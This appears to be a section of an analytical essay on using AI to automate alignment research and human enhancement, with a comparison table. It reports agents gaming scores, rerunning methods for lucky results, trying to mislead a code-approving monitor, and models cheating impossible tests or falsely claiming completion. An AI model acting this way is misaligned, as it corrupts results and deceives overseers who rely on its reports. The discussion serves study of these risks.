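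### Automating alignment research

Recent evidence is by far the strongest for this job. People give a team of AI agents a safety problem, computing power and a way to measure success, and the agents return a training method and sometimes a better-behaved model.

An early example is the agent in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which reduced failures such as political bias by giving models extra training. A more ambitious experiment followed in April, when Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They gave nine Claude agents a small version of the problem of training a model stronger than its teacher, which people will face with superintelligence.

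The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the strong student would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. A student that reaches 70% with the weak teacher's help has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

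The agents' success generalized poorly. The researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming tasks. One worked on both, and the other failed on programming. When they tried one of the leading ideas on a production-scale Claude model, it raised the score by half a point, which is indistinguishable from chance. They suspect they applied it badly.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, although the researchers had worked hard to prevent such shortcuts. In the mathematics task, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher.

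#### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the approach on problems closer to everyday AI safety. They chose ten:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals ("jailbreaks")
- following instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
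- power seeking
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper. A monitoring AI then checked the code, and if the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see each other's results but were not allowed to use test questions or copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

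A separate program scored each trained model on three to five public tests, measuring how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed. It combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the distance on three tests has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

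According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. The best method for each failure also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations. These results are much better evidence of real improvement than a high score on the original tests.

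For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose methods, and they produced 30 for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly. The people had to submit a method without seeing how it performed and could not revise it, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three points, the best score would be about eight points too high.

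The comparison with human researchers in Anthropic's summary can also mislead. The summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance on deception, while six human researchers' methods closed 20% on average. The same page says that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

The experiment still shows that agents can try many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model costs compared with the $150 paid to the human researchers. The agents did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to start from. People mattered more in choosing the failures and building the tests.

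A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, which still tended to reveal cheating, and Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

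#### A model and its successor

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what a company would need. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score in Petri's audits after about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, is at 72%.

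This is impressive, but less so than it appears. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve its score in the audit that produced the 65%. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

Anthropic's research blog titles the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which is a stronger claim than the paper's own title. "Well-characterized" describes the result better than "reliably" because the agents can work only on a failure that somebody has already learned to measure.

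#### Where nobody can keep score

Before anyone uses a powerful AI to end the acute risk period, somebody has to decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that it is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that relying on automated research could make this decision catastrophically wrong, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it.

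They worry about tasks that have no clear measure of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. One example is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a much stronger AI in the world. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that share the same weakness.

Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or to be secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten studies each double the odds that it is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies provide no evidence. Then the chance of a hidden goal is about 10%, a hundred times higher, even if every study was done competently.

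Human researchers make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI, because copies of one model share the same blind spots and can produce more papers than anyone has time to read carefully. Training also rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Current models give little reason for confidence. When a programming task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

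In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. In this case, the later experiment may be the release of a misaligned AI.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith accepts much of this. He is fairly optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and less so about what he calls conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. He proposes automating the first kind and using it to find better ways to check the second. The 2026 experiments support the first half of that plan, but there is no comparable evidence yet for the second half, on which the safety decision depends.

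To do all of alignment research, an AI would have to match the best human alignment researchers, which means understanding very well how to train AI. For that reason, Yudkowsky thought alignment research was one of the worst places to start. A company can begin the work without anyone else's consent. But a perfect alignment method would end the acute risk period only if every other developer used it or somebody stopped those who didn't.

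### Enhancing human intelligence or emulating brains

Carlsmith's plan assumes that people can adequately supervise the first AIs that do research. If they can't, one alternative is to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith reports that, as of early 2024, MIRI's leaders thought humans shouldn't try to align AI at their present level of intelligence, and should leave alignment to people who had been enhanced, for example by uploading.

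AI could contribute to human enhancement by helping to map the connections between neurons, design brain scanners, and analyse animal experiments. The result might be a medical treatment, a device that connects a brain to a computer, or a working emulation of a particular person. This approach is attractive because an enhanced human may start out with human values, which developers would otherwise have to work out how to give to an AI.

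People could check part of the result without trusting the AI that helped produce it. Ordinary tests would show whether a treatment made people better at solving problems, and friends could question an emulation about its past. People would find it much harder to tell whether somebody's values had shifted slightly, or whether an emulation would stay sane for a thousand subjective years. In Cederborg's scenario, the enhanced people discover a shift in values only in themselves, and have reason to keep quiet about it.

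Uploading research could also cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. Arbital lists uploading as a potential pivotal act, but it also lists a complete, detailed scan of a human brain as an example of an existential catastrophe. Somebody could use the scan to work out how the brain learns and then quickly build a misaligned AI that learns the same way. Whoever made the scan would have to guard it as carefully as the weights of a dangerous model.

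Time is probably the greatest obstacle. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and even a promising treatment would need years of trials. If the work took 15 years, a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe would compound to 54% before it was finished. Carlsmith supports cautious and ethical work of this kind, but worries that it would require stopping AI development for too long.

This is the only one of the four jobs whose direct result Arbital counts as potentially pivotal, and only if the gain is large enough. The enhanced people would still have to solve the alignment problem. Volunteers would have to consent, and medical regulators would have to approve. Whoever owned the computer could copy, restart or switch off an emulation, so a volunteer would be agreeing to things no patient has ever had to consider. If the work needed a long halt to AI development, the United States and China would also have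 to agree to the halt.

### The four jobs compared

| Job | Would it end the acute risk period? | Capability needed | Can people check the result without trusting the AI? | Who must consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing software and infrastructure | No, but it makes theft and escape harder | Expert programming and proof-writing on a very large scale | Yes, for whatever people can specify | The owner of each system |
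| Monitoring chips and verifying an agreement | Only as part of an enforced agreement | Fairly narrow analysis of images, records and chip activity | Alarms, yes; missed violations, only in part | The United States, China, most other states and chip makers |
| Automating alignment research | Only if other developers use the results or somebody stops them | Up to the level of the best human researchers | Progress on measurable failures, largely; overall safety, not yet | One company to begin; its rivals to adopt the results |
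| Enhancing people or emulating brains | Possibly, if the gain is very large and there is time to use it | Advanced neuroscience and medicine; the level is unknown | Intelligence, yes; values and long-term sanity, hardly | Volunteers and regulators, and governments if AI has to wait |
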